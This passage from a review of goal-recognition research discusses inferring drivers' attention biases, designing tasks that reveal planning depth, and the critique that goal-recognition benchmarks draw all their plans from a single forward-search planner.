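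The paper's own method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well in this simple world, but had more trouble with a bias to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers attend to parked cars anyway, which hides the bias. In a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings, the method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers, using about 12 minutes of driving from each.

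These results don't yet show that modelling attention improves goal inference, because the observer already knew each driver's goal and inferred only the biases. The drivers were also programs that followed the model exactly. Banerjee and colleagues leave tests on human behaviour and joint inference of rewards and biases to future work. An observer that sees only a few seconds of a stranger's movement couldn't estimate three biases from it, but might use averages learned from other people. Rawat and Rust describe a related approach from economics, in which the agent decides how much information to gather by weighing its benefits against its cost. The observer then tests whether any reward function would explain the agent's choices.

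How much an observer can learn about someone's planning also depends on the setting. Watching a person walk down a corridor with a single route reveals nothing about how far ahead they plan. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) calculates in advance which version of a planning task would reveal most about a person's planning depth and memory. In the paper's simulations, no single version was best by every measure. An engineer who wants to correct for limited planning depth or memory may therefore need a separate task designed to measure them.

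The evidence for models of agents with limited search has a similar gap. These models matched people's judgements of failed plans well, but a model with the plain detour weight recognised the true goals of simulated agents more often.

### Test paths from a single planner

A wrong model can go unnoticed if the test agents share its assumptions. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that the standard test problems for goal recognition all come from planners that search forward from the start, using an estimate of the remaining distance. Such planners tend to produce one kind of plan, even when an agent might choose among many, so a recognition program can score well because it suits that kind of plan.

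In one example, an agent stacks four lettered blocks, and the observer sees a random half of its actions. Across five different plans for building the same tower, a well-known program that looks for landmarks identified the right tower only once.

Much of the program's apparent drop in accuracy on the new problems seems to come from a stricter standard. On the old tests, its accuracy was 85% with a tenth of the actions visible and 95% with half of them visible. (This measure also gives credit for correctly rejecting wrong goals.) On the new problems, the figures were 76% and 91% when the program had to succeed on all five versions of each problem. But passing all five is harder than passing one, whichever planner made the plans. A program that was right 90% of the time on each version independently would get all five right only 59% of the time. When Abdelwahed and colleagues required success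 on just three of the five, accuracy was 82% and 97%, close to the old results. The evidence that the program was tuned to one planner is therefore weaker than the 76% and 91% figures alone would indicate.

Their criticism of the tests is still right, and it applies well beyond landmarks. Many simulated agents used to test goal inference follow the same equations as the observer. The new test problems contain more varied plans, but these also come from a single planner, not from people. Varied plans also don't test what happens when the true goal is missing from the program's list. A researcher could test this by deleting the true goal and counting how often the program still gives a wrong one a high probability. Fisac and colleagues came close with the walk back to a place missing from the drone's list of goals, but they measured the drone's distance and speed, not the probabilities it gave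 to the listed goals.
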